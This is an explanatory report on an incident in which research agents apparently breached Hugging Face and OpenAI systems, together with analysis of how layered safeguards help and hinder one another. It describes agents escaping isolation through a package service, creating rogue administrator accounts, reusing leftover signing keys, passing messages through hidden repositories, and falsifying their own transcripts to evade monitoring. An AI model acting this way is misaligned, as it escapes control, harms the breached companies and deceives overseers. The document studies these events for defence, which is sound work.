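Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside its research systems. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, so on 20 July the companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack.

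The alert that led OpenAI to discover its role in the Hugging Face breach came from separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure. If the agents had not targeted that infrastructure, OpenAI might have discovered its role later or learned of it from Hugging Face.

OpenAI then stopped the evaluations, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled the 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages. It cut the test environment off from outside networks, removed the package service from it and began rebuilding the compromised systems. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models, but six days later staff found one more version still running. A company can only complete containment if it has a full list of what it runs, and the records that support verification can also help provide that list.

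Some agents had also left behind the means to regain access. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier activity linked to the incident had left in the service's storage. They used it to create new administrator credentials, which the service accepted because the signatures were valid. The accounts agent's poisoned note could similarly restart a fraud after a clean reinstallation.

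#### What an incident can show

The July events show that a well-resourced developer's protections can fail together, and they reveal weaknesses that a benchmark would probably not include. But one incident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. It also can't establish which missing layer would have prevented the attack, because nobody can rerun the attack with that layer in place.

OpenAI claims that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is plausible, since hundreds of agents openly discussed the attack. But a guardrail that flags a recording of the events might still miss agents that are trying to evade it. METR found that the agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, the records of what they thought and did. Around 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all of them small.

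METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it also has limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on data from OpenAI, and there was so much of it that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, apart from noted exceptions, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. The assignment did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs.

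According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would fix the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### How the elements help one another

Limiting agents' authority can make a detector far more useful. In the earlier example of a company whose agents process a million items a day, only 1.9 percent of the detector's alerts were real. Suppose the company restricts its agents so that only 10,000 of those items can lead to a payment or a change to a record, and that these include all 100 attacks. If the same detector checks only these items, it still catches 95 attacks but raises only about 50 false alarms, so roughly two in three alerts are real.

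A verified baseline also helps detect intrusions. When OpenAI's responders examined the package service on 5 July, they found a user account, plug-ins and settings that nobody had authorised. They could recognise these as signs of an intrusion only because they knew what the service should contain. With signed records of the approved set-up, a program could make the same comparison every few minutes. Unlike a statistical alarm, a mismatch with a fixed hash almost always reflects a real change, although the change may be a legitimate one that somebody forgot to record.

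Detection in turn supplies material for updates. Anthropic used the attacks that Apollo Research found to improve auto mode's judge, and OpenAI passed the flaws its agents had exploited to the maker of the package service. On a smaller scale, the accounts company could turn every email that staff confirm as malicious into a regression test for the next model, as long as staff remove suppliers' personal data first. If developers also train the model on these emails, they need to keep some out of the training data, or the test will only measure how well the model has memorized them.

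The evidence for these benefits is mostly examples and calculations. These show how one element can help another, but they don't measure how much a typical company gains.

### How they interfere

Each added component can also become a target. OpenAI's package service was meant partly to keep agents off the public internet, but the agents used it to get out. METR reports that the agents also expected the scoring program to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check. Companies should therefore assume that anything an agent believes about how it is monitored may affect its behavior, and should keep logs where the agent can't write to them.

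Fast repairs leave less time for tests. OpenAI spent two days fixing the first compromise, restarted the evaluations on 7 July and lost control again on 8 July. No one can know whether another week of testing would have uncovered the second route, which also relied on a previously unknown flaw. But the restart shows why fixing only the flaw an attacker used is not enough when the same component has other weaknesses. Keeping the service out of the test environment until it had passed a wider review would have delayed research but probably prevented the breach.

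A hole in the containment may have changed the model. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the package service. If some agents earned rewards that way, training could have taught later versions to look for the same help. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Nobody has shown that this training caused the July attack, and whether it did is one of the questions METR would like investigators to answer. If it did, the model and the isolation did not fail independently, because the earlier failure of the isolation made the model more likely to fail.

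Improving one element can make another unnecessary. Anthropic used to attach a reminder to the files that Claude Code read, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic removed the reminder after concluding that it no longer measurably improved security for any of its models. Without such tests, a company may keep a layer that adds delay without improving security.

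Improving a model can also turn a safeguard's fallback into a weak point. When certain safety classifiers flag a request to Claude Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic found that this combination scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment than Opus 5 alone, because the newer model is better aligned. Anthropic still considers the combination safer overall, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing serious harm.

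The same design would be a mistake for the accounts agent, because passing suspicious emails to an older model would send the most dangerous messages to the model that is easier to mislead. The harness should send those emails to a clerk instead, and the company should review that choice whenever it replaces the model.
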